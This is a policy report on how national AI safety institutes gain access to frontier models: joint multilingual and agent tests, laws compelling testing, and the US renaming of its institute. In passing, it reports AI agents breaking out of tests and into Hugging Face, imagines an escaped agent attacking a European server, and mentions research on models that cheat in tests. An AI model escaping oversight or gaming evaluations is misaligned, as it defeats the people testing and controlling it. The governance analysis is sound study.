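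Singapore has four official languages, so it has good reason to care how models behave outside English. Its best-known work on this is the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, in which people from several countries try to provoke harmful answers. The first round, in late 2024, looked for cultural bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. The testers wrote prompts in their own languages as well as in English, because an engineer in California may not recognize a stereotype that is obvious to someone in Jakarta. The Japan AI Safety Institute has kept taking part, and it brought private Japanese security companies to the January 2026 round. Singapore's institute has also published reports on the Network's joint tests.

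Singapore also specialises in testing applications, the finished products that companies build on top of a model. A bank's chatbot may run on an American model, but the bank decides what instructions to give it, which documents it can read and when it should pass a customer to a person. The bank can get any of these choices wrong even if the underlying model is safe. In 2025 the authority and its partners ran a pilot that matched companies using AI with specialist testing firms.

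This kind of work needs no permission from a frontier lab, because the bank already has the product and can let anyone examine it. So Singapore's programme would continue even if every lab refused to deal with the institute. Because the labs aren't involved, the work also puts little pressure on them. If testers find that the chatbot gives away account details, the bank can change its instructions or block certain questions, and the model's developer may never hear about it.

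Singapore has gained a niche, and other governments in the region come there to learn. Its contact with US labs has been over models already on the market, and no known published agreement gives its institute access to unreleased ones.

### Australia: starting with help from Britain

Australia announced its institute in November 2025, two years after AISI opened, and set aside A$29.9 million for it within the industry department. In May 2026 it made an agreement with AISI. The agreement is a sensible start for a latecomer, because AISI's testing software is free and its staff have already made many of the mistakes a new team would make. But the agreement is much less likely to bring Australia early access to models, because AISI may not be free to pass them on. If AISI shared a summary of its results instead, Australian officials would learn about a danger but have no say in how the lab responds.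 Australia may do better by dealing with the companies directly, since Anthropic already has an office there and the government is a large potential customer.

### Is there really no access, or is it secret?

The evidence is strongest for South Korea, where the responsible ministry has said explicitly that the institute had tested no model before release. A ministry trying to present its institute favorably would be unlikely to hide such a test.

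Japan's Cabinet Office wrote in April 2026 that the country's AI Safety Institute could not evaluate models by itself, and listed testing before release among the things that foreign institutes did and Japan's did not. A lab could have shown the institute an unreleased model since then, but the team would have had only a few months to learn how to test it.

The evidence that Canada, Singapore and Australia lacked access is weaker, because it is only an absence of public reports. AISI has tested many models without announcing it, and an institute in Ottawa or Singapore could have promised a lab the same confidentiality. The Korean ministry's list doesn't rule this out, because it covers only evaluations that governments have published.

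Secret access to models still seems unlikely. Governments like to announce their dealings with famous companies, and Japan held a meeting with its prime minister to mark an agreement to exchange information. A government with better access would probably have mentioned it, even if it could not name the model. The labs also have little reason to offer access, since a fifth institute running the same cyber tests as AISI would tell them almost nothing new.

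Language tests are the most likely exception. A Korean or Singaporean team could run a useful set in a few days by sending ordinary questions to a model with its safeguards on. This is one of the least risky forms of access for a lab, and the lab would learn about problems that British testers are poorly equipped to find. If OpenAI or Anthropic will not allow even this before a launch, their memoranda with Korea and Japan are probably more about selling AI there than about testing it.

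## Do the institutes gain influence by working together?

Institutes that cannot get early access to models on their own might hope to get it as a group. Nine countries and the EU belong to the Network, which ran its first joint test in 2024 and published its first common guidance in 2026. This work has helped the smaller institutes learn how to test, but there is no public record of a frontier lab giving the Network an unreleased model.

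### Ten members and a new name

The Network grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the EU endorsed that May. Two of the endorsers, Germany and Italy, did not become members when the Network launched in San Francisco six months later, and Kenya joined without having endorsed the statement. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China and India are not members.

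The United States led the first meeting. Britain became the Network's coordinator in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members also confirmed the Network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As coordinator, Britain helps shape the common work, but the announcement doesn't give it authority over the other members or give the Network authority over any company.

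The United States gave up leadership of the network but remained a member. When the members agreed on a list of good testing practices in February 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, also announced it, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

### Three joint tests

| Exercise | Members named as taking part | Models | What they tested |
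| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, October and November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from others | Llama 3.1 405B, open-weight | School maths, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages |
| Languages, published June 2025 | All except the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | Safeguards in ten languages, and cyber skills |
| Agents, published July 2025 | All except the US | Four unnamed models in the main tests: one closed and three open-weight | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking tasks |

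In the pilot, three institutes gave the same maths questions to the same model and got different scores. Singapore first scored 89.9%, while the US institute scored 96.4%. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams compared their code and records and traced the gap to the settings that controlled how their software picked out the model's final answer and how much room the model had to reason. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

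The American and British teams also got different scores on the reading test, because the Americans had spent longer improving their prompts. They scored 82.7, while the British, who had used basic instructions, scored 73.3. Neither team had made a mistake, but a lab that received a bad result from a new institute could reasonably blame the method. That objection is harder to sustain when institutes use the same methods.

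*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and people who knew each language judged the answers. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, a model sometimes opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. The members also ran more than 130,000 cyber security prompts, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

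The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks and the smaller one in about 23%. These figures are less alarming than they look, because refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, and in some tasks so did being unable to use a tool. Each model also had only one run per language, and some of the translated tools did not work properly.

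The more useful finding was that two AI models gave different marks from the human judges on the same work in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. The models' marks were usually more lenient, so an institute that relied on automatic marking alone would probably have thought the agents safer than they were.

AISI led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU AI Office. The two models tested stopped improving before using a million tokens. Models in 2026 could use far more, so shared methods need frequent revision.

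### Did the tests involve the labs?

None of these exercises required a lab's cooperation. Most of the models were open-weight, and for the closed model in the third exercise, the testers only had to send it tasks and read what it did, as a paying customer could. That model was probably on the market, since its developer had already described its language abilities.

In autumn 2024, the day before the San Francisco meeting, AISI and the American institute published their pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Singapore's team had been meeting experts from both institutes every week to work on Llama, but it had no part in that test.

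The Network also gave up the pressure of bad publicity, which requires no access. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but not which one got which score. Seah and colleagues do not name theirs. Both exercises were meant to improve methods rather than rank products, and anonymity probably made it easier for the members to agree on a text. But no company had to explain a poor result to its customers. The second report includes lessons for developers, but there is no public record of Google or Mistral changing a model because of them.

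### What the Network asks of evaluators

The members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which takes its author's name from the Network's new initials, is for testers outside the companies that build models. It covers tests that software can mark, using questions that somebody else has already written. The Network asks these evaluators to:

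- decide what ability they want to measure, and why, before choosing the questions;
- improve their prompts on 70 to 80% of the questions and report scores only from the rest;
- record the model version, the settings and whether the safeguards were on;
- compare an AI grader's marks with human judgements on a sample;
- repeat each question, state the uncertainty and keep complete records;
- read those records for cheating, and for signs that the model recognised the test.

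This is sound advice, and a new institute that followed it would avoid the errors of the pilot. Much of it was already available from AISI and in an American guide, NIST AI 800-2. The Network didn't cover tests of safeguards, agents and dangerous tendencies, human uplift studies, or how to write new tests and interpret the results. These tasks are harder and include most of what a lab might want from a government tester, so an institute could follow all of the Network's guidance and still have little to offer Anthropic.

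The smaller members help decide the common methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three papers that members published around the meeting. Singapore wrote about testing whole products, and France wrote about what to prioritize when money is short. The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while holding back details that would help an attacker. This gives an institute with a few dozen staff real influence among governments. The members plan to work on agents next, which would bring the guidance closer to the tests that labs find difficult.

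### Do pairs of countries share more?

AISI has information that its partners would like, including the results of tests on unreleased models. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorts such information by how risky it is to share. She would share testing software, standards and lessons about running an institute with the whole Network by default. She would decide case by case on detailed methods, and on the results of pre-release tests once the model is public. She would keep test results for unreleased models, and access to the models themselves, out of the Network, though two close allies might still share them with each other.

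Her main reason is that labs cooperate voluntarily, so a company can stop sharing its secrets if it sees them passed to ten governments. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, raise a related problem for Germany's new institute, which began inside two agencies with enforcement powers. A company might withhold information from the institute's scientists if it thought a regulator could get it. The same worry would apply to anything AISI passed to the full Network, because one member, the EU AI Office, enforces a law.

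Agreements between two countries could avoid this, but most of them cover the same ground as the Network. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on 30 June 2026, three weeks after the German government decided to create its institute. They promise to share good practice, align their research priorities and exchange expertise, but do not mention confidential results (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*). Pralle and colleagues write that Germany will depend heavily on what foreign partners choose to share until it builds its own capacity.

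Britain and Canada have gone furthest in working together. They announced a partnership in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will improve how they share information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, whose agencies have decades of practice in guarding one another's secrets. AISI could plausibly use this route to warn Canadian officials about a model's dangerous ability before the model is released.

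Even so, the two governments promised only to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, not to share test results. AISI's contracts with the labs may also forbid it from passing on what it learns. As with Australia, a warning would help Canada defend itself more than it would increase its influence over the labs.

In Asia, the institutes have begun to work together without Britain or the United States. South Korea and Singapore tested whether AI agents leak private data during ordinary customer service and office work, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, and 30 people attended. The Koreans presented their work on attacking models that handle images and sound as well as text, and the Japanese presented a set of safety tests they are building.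 The two sides announced no signed agreement or joint plan, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026). No published arrangement among these countries commits one institute to share its privileged findings with another.

### Why would a lab listen to ten institutes?

The first argument for the Network is that shared methods are more convenient for the labs. Ten institutes with ten different methods would be a nuisance to any company, and Thurnherr argues that common standards would let companies spend their effort on safety measures instead of conflicting demands. A small institute's results are also harder to dismiss when they match AISI's.

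Common testing methods could also influence the labs through their customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect a large market for private firms that test AI products, and suggest that Inspect could become its standard tool. If banks and hospitals began to expect such tests before buying a model, labs would have a commercial reason to do well on them. That would give the institutes real influence, but not soon, as the Network published its first guide only in July.

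Singapore offers the best evidence so far that a small member can get a lab's attention. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed a memorandum with the country's digital ministry on 14 October 2026 and pledged technical exchanges on evaluating its models. Singapore had led the Network's language tests and half of the agent exercise, so Anthropic had good reason to take its testers seriously. But the company announced the memorandum as it opened a Singapore office, and the agreement also covers AI adoption, so Anthropic might well have signed it without the Network.

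The record of access fits much better with the sceptical view that labs deal with one or two capable testers and everyone else receives methods. Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU have all obtained models to test, but none of them got one by belonging to the Network. The British and the Americans got the pre-release tests of 2024, and Japan obtained Mythos through its finance minister. The EU's cyber security agency began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of its own talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

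Agreeing on methods could even make this worse for the smaller members, because a lab could let AISI run the common test and refer the other nine to the results. Language testing is still their best chance, and the Network could make it easier for a lab to accept by requiring only one arrangement. The members could ask for a single pre-release test in ten languages, run from Singapore, with native speakers in each country judging the answers, though there is no public sign that they have done so.

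## Can a government compel a foreign AI company to submit a model for testing?

AISI has tested unreleased models only because companies chose to share them. A government could require access by law, but it could enforce that law only against a company with assets or business on its territory. Among the EU, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Canada and Singapore, only the EU has an express power to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. That power applies only if the company has put the model on the European market.

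### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its power to make people obey them (jurisdiction to enforce). A state may make rules about conduct abroad if it has a real connection to that conduct, such as harm to its own people. But it may not send officials into another country to search an office or seize a computer unless that country agrees.

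The classic case arose in 1926, when the French steamer Lotus hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people from the Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that international law did not forbid this. But Turkey could try him only because the Lotus had sailed on to Constantinople, where the authorities arrested him. If the ship had turned back to France, Turkey's law would have been just as valid but much harder to enforce.

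Parliament could require every AI developer in the world to send its next model to AISI, and British courts would apply the law. But British officials couldn't enter a data centre in California and copy the weights. American courts would be unlikely to help, since they don't normally enforce other countries' penal laws.

A government's leverage over a foreign AI company depends on what the company has, or wants, inside the country. The strongest lever is usually market access. The government can set conditions that the company must meet before it sells a product there, and can order the product's withdrawal if the company doesn't meet them. It can also impose fines, which a law can set as a share of worldwide revenue, but it can collect them only from money and property within its reach, or from a company that pays because it wants to keep trading there.

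Some laws also require a foreign company to appoint a local representative. This gives officials someone to send a demand to, so the company can't claim it never arrived, but a representative who only receives correspondence can't hand over a model. A local office with staff is more useful to a government because courts can give orders to the subsidiary and its employees. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is more exposed to British courts than Anthropic is. However, if a company's London office is only a sales team, its staff may have no access to the model's weights.

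A foreign company with little to lose in Britain can defy its regulators. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to ignore a British regulator because they have offices in London and customers across the country.

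### What the laws outside Europe allow

Britain has no law for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. They include the lack of statutory powers to obtain a model, the lack of any power to halt a release, and insufficient controls on what companies do with a model before they release it.

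South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the most ambitious of the Asian laws. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users (Article 4). Under Article 32, companies whose systems exceed a threshold of training computation must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, alongside other conditions. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a domestic agent.

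If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order the company to correct the breach. The Act does not expressly let the ministry test a model before release, which is consistent with the ministry's admission in August that it had no legal channel for receiving one. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A fine that small would not make a frontier lab change a launch date. The order to correct a breach matters more, because a company that defied it would come into conflict with the government of a country where it wants to grow.

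Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies that develop or use AI are expected to cooperate with government measures. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but the Act sets no penalty for ignoring it. The amendment proposed in November 2026 would add penalties, but a duty to prevent cyberattacks doesn't by itself give the Japanese institute a right to see the model.

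Canada proposed a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025. The act would have let a minister demand records from companies responsible for "high-impact" systems, order an audit if there were grounds to suspect a breach, and stop the use of a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The maximum fine would have been the greater of C$25 million and 5% of global revenue. But the act would not have required developers to submit each new model to the Canadian institute before launch.

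Singapore has chosen voluntary frameworks and testing tools over a general AI statute. Its institute can ask Anthropic for a model under the memorandum the company signed in October, but Anthropic can refuse.

### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

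The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has powers that build on one another:

- Under Article 91 it can require documents and other information, including the company's own safety tests.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can ask for access through the ordinary programming interface or by other technical means, including to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work.
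- Under Article 93 it can ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that refuses access for an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission would have to collect the fine inside the EU, but a company with subsidiaries and thousands of business customers there has substantial assets and revenue to lose.

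These powers belong to the Commission. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) argues that the Act "falls short of spelling out minimum conditions" for access by outside researchers. A university laboratory still needs the company's permission to examine a closed model, unless the Commission appoints the laboratory's staff as experts.

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Little is public about how the Commission has used its powers in the first four months. The law may still have helped the EU's cyber security agency negotiate access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew that the Commission would soon be able to make formal demands.

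### One model, six legal systems

Suppose an American company trains a very capable model in California. Its engineers use the model for three months to write software and help with research. The company then sells it only to organisations in the United States.

During training and the three months of internal use, the company answers mainly to California. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California can require this because the company, its computers and its managers are there. But a summary of the company's own assessment falls far short of a government test. The federal government has blunter powers,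 and used them in June 2026 to take two American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

The EU has very little legal power over the model at this stage. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that plans a European launch may have to notify the Commission once it knows the model will cross the 10^25 threshold, but the company in this example has no such plan. The Act's preamble also exempts a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

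That exclusion could be disputed. If the unreleased model writes most of the code for a chatbot that the company sells in Germany, a regulator could argue that the model is essential to the product. The company would reply that German customers use only the chatbot, not the model that helped build it. A court might have to decide, and its ruling would come long after the three months had ended.

Selling a model to a hospital in Ohio doesn't place it on the EU market, so US sales barely change the European position. If an American customer builds the model into its own product and sells that product in France, the Act applies again. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, the customer may count as the model's provider if the original developer had clearly ruled out European use. The Commission could then send its demands to the customer, which may not have the weights or the test records.

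South Korea's law applies slightly more broadly, since it covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users. If somebody used the model to attack a Korean bank, the ministry could argue that the law applied. But it would probably be making that argument after the attack, to a company with no Korean sales of that model, and threatening a $20,000 fine.

| Government | Training and internal use | Sales to US organisations only | Later sales in its own market |
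| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | No clear power to test | No clear power to test | Can demand information and access, order withdrawal and impose large fines |
| South Korea | Probably none | Arguable if Korean users or markets suffer effects | Can demand safety reports, inspect and order corrections; small fines |
| Britain | None | None | None specific to frontier models |
| Japan | Can ask for cooperation | Can ask for cooperation | Can give guidance, without penalties |
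| Canada | None | None | None specific to frontier models |
| Singapore | Can ask under a voluntary agreement | Can ask under a voluntary agreement | Can ask under a voluntary agreement |

Market-access rules fail here because they only let a government block sales of a model if the company refuses a test. A company that isn't selling the model in that country loses nothing by refusing, and one that fears a demanding test can delay its release there. The model can still cause harm in a country where it isn't for sale. For example, an agent that escapes from a test in California could break into a European server.

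A government could try to close the gap by regulating the company instead of the model. Britain could, for example, forbid a company to sell *any* AI product in the country unless it let AISI test its most capable model, even if the company used that model only internally. The company would then risk losing its existing British revenue. But carrying out the threat would cut off products that Britain's own banks, hospitals and government departments already use, so the company might reasonably doubt that ministers would do it.

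### Britain's argument over a testing law

Debate over a testing law resumed in 2026 as AI agents began to break out of tests. On 8 July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), he also said that AISI already received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. This was more than he had been willing to tell MPs in January, and it supported his argument that the voluntary system worked.

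Then OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). In a reply to the business committee that month, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

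Ministers came closest to new powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, health and water. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the bill could better address AI cyber attacks and loss of control, including the reporting of near misses. The government then tabled a new clause. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their models and punish those that refuse.

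Smith was writing an opinion article against the clause, and Narayan described his aims much more narrowly. By Smith's account, the power would depend on use in Britain, so a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relied on its model. Officials might then be able to examine a model after British operators had adopted it, but not the Californian model in the example, which no British operator can buy. A month after the clause appeared, the business committee still listed powers over model access as missing.

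By December the security services and the business department disagreed about testing. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release. She wanted such checks to become an established requirement, as they are for aircraft and medicines, and to include open-weight models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with £80 million for AISI.

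The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a testing law the next day, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main worry was that Britain would lose access to the best models, which he called "counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Reynolds was partly answering a different proposal, a law to slow AI development. A duty to let AISI test a model for two weeks is a much smaller burden on a company than a duty to stop building it, and the case against a slowdown doesn't automatically apply to testing.

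### Would compulsion spoil the cooperation?

Reynolds worries that a company might delay or skip a product's British launch. Some evidence suggests that rules have this effect. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But the gap between Britain and the EU is only four percentage points, and Britain had no frontier testing law, so other rules or ordinary business decisions must explain much of its 7%. Most of the data predates the Commission's power to impose fines under the AI Act, so the effect could grow.

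Apple's dispute with the Home Office is a more dramatic precedent. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud data. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers, and the US government objected. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but newspapers later reported a second order, limited to British users. Apple believed that complying would weaken its product. A confidential test wouldn't weaken a model, so an AI company would have less reason to withdraw its product over one.

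The harder objection is that a company that complied unwillingly might give testers little useful help. A law can require a company to open an account for AISI by a certain date, but it is much harder to require engineers to explain why a model behaves oddly or to volunteer a worrying result. AISI's best tests also depend on specially prepared versions of a model and quick help when something breaks. If the company's answers could lead to a fine, its lawyers would want to read them first, and the correspondence could easily take up all the time in a two-week test.

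Aircraft and drug manufacturers give their regulators enormous amounts of technical detail, partly because they can't sell their products without approval. But those regulators control entry to a market the companies want, and they have had decades to define a sufficient test. AISI is still revising its methods from month to month. eWeek points out that a testing law would also have to settle whether it covered only the underlying model or the whole agent, with its tools, passwords and internet access. If it covered only the model, a lab could comply without ever showing AISI the agent it planned to sell.

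Supporters of a law answer that voluntary access depends on the company's continued willingness, since a lab can stop sharing models with AISI without breaking British law. The business committee added that cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A law could also bind labs that have never volunteered, whereas a purely voluntary system puts the most pressure on companies that already take part.

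AISI had no legal remedy when the White House put a hold on new models in September 2026. If a British law had required the labs to submit their models, they would have been caught between two governments, and would almost certainly have obeyed the one that controls their headquarters, data centres and exports. The law might still have helped by giving them a reason to argue with Washington. In a statement, Narayan credited the return of access to weeks of talks with the labs and the US government, including some at the United Nations and some at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King had gathered leading developers.

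A reserve power would probably be the least damaging form of compulsion. AISI would keep agreeing tests with companies, and a separate regulator could order access only if a company selling in Britain refused. Separating the two bodies would avoid the conflict of roles that Germany's institute faces. The power would protect AISI if a lab lost interest in cooperating, but it would not cover models kept off the British market or override orders from Washington.

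Only the United States can close those last two gaps for American labs, which is one reason to seek an international agreement. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which independent experts could check that developers were managing the risks. For now, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. Even if the compact were signed, the American government would have to enforce it in California.

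## Did the US turn away from "safety" change what the institutes do?

The change affected the American institute more than the British one. AISI dropped bias as a research topic, on which it had published almost nothing, and kept the rest of its research. CAISI also kept testing models, but in 2026 it lost two directors in four months and some of its freedom to publish. The two institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they tested a Chinese model.

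### Paris, Munich and Washington

JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. His examples were the EU's laws on online content and data protection, which are binding, unlike AISI's voluntary tests.

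Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed the summit's declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but Britain and the United States refused. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Americans gave no reasons. The Law Gazette suggested that the two governments had opposite reasons for refusing, since the British wanted a firmer text and Vance wanted less regulation.

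Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners.

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed AISI at the Munich Security Conference. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but said Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits without reducing its risks. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run with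 the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. Kyle also said AISI's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with adding a team and excluding a subject, unless AISI was already doing very little on bias.

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute CAISI on 3 June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). In the same statement, he promised to keep AI systems secure. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, found the language somewhat contradictory and saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was more relieved and described the change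 as the institute's core mission continuing under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

### Is the "Super Intelligence" centre still CAISI?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which AISI named as a partner in October 2026, is CAISI under its newest name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model among the centre's own news. The centre's tasks also match, almost word for word, those the Commerce Department gave CAISI in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

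On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the order that introduced the new term, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. NIST, which houses the centre, was still calling it CAISI in August, so the order almost certainly led to the new name in the weeks that followed. Unlike the June 2025 change, the new name came with no new mandate.

### What the mandates kept and dropped

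Kyle (2025) explained the British changes more fully in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He said work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance. He kept loss of control within AISI's remit, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He had also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

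| Subject | AISI's plan of 2023 | AISI from February 2025 | CAISI from June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological, chemical and cyber risks | Included under misuse | Central | Central |
| Fraud and other crime | Not listed separately | New team with the Home Office | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept | Not listed |
| Effects on society | Included | Absent from the announcement, but research continued | Not listed |
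| Bias and free speech | At most a part of effects on society | Excluded | Not listed, though it had orders to check Chinese models for censorship |
| Foreign models | Not listed separately | Told to test models from anywhere | Central |
| Other countries' AI rules | None | None | To guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology |

CAISI's list limits its national security tests to "demonstrable risks" and gives cyber, biological and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control may not qualify, because much of the concern is about future systems. But the list is a poor guide to what the staff study. NIST's website features CAISI's research on models that cheat in tests, which is closely related to loss of control.

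The old US institute had also worked on security. It set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA) to test models for national security risks. CAISI kept and expanded the taskforce (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*).

The last row of the table matters most to a middle power. CAISI is AISI's closest partner, and part of CAISI's job is to oppose foreign regulation that Washington considers excessive. If Britain or Canada proposed compulsory testing, the American officials who understood the proposal best might have instructions to argue against it.

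### A rough count of AISI's publications

AISI's blog lists 97 posts from February 2024 to late October 2026, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after it. Sorting them by title and summary gives a rough idea of how its public work changed. The categories overlap slightly, and many posts on tools, staffing and partnerships fit none of them.

| Subject | 25 posts before | 72 posts after |
| --- | --- | --- |
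| "Cyber" in the title | 0 | 10 |
| Fraud and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Models that misbehave or escape oversight | 1 | About 16 |
| Influence on people, such as persuasion | 1 | 4 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 2 |
| Bias or free speech | 0 | 0 |

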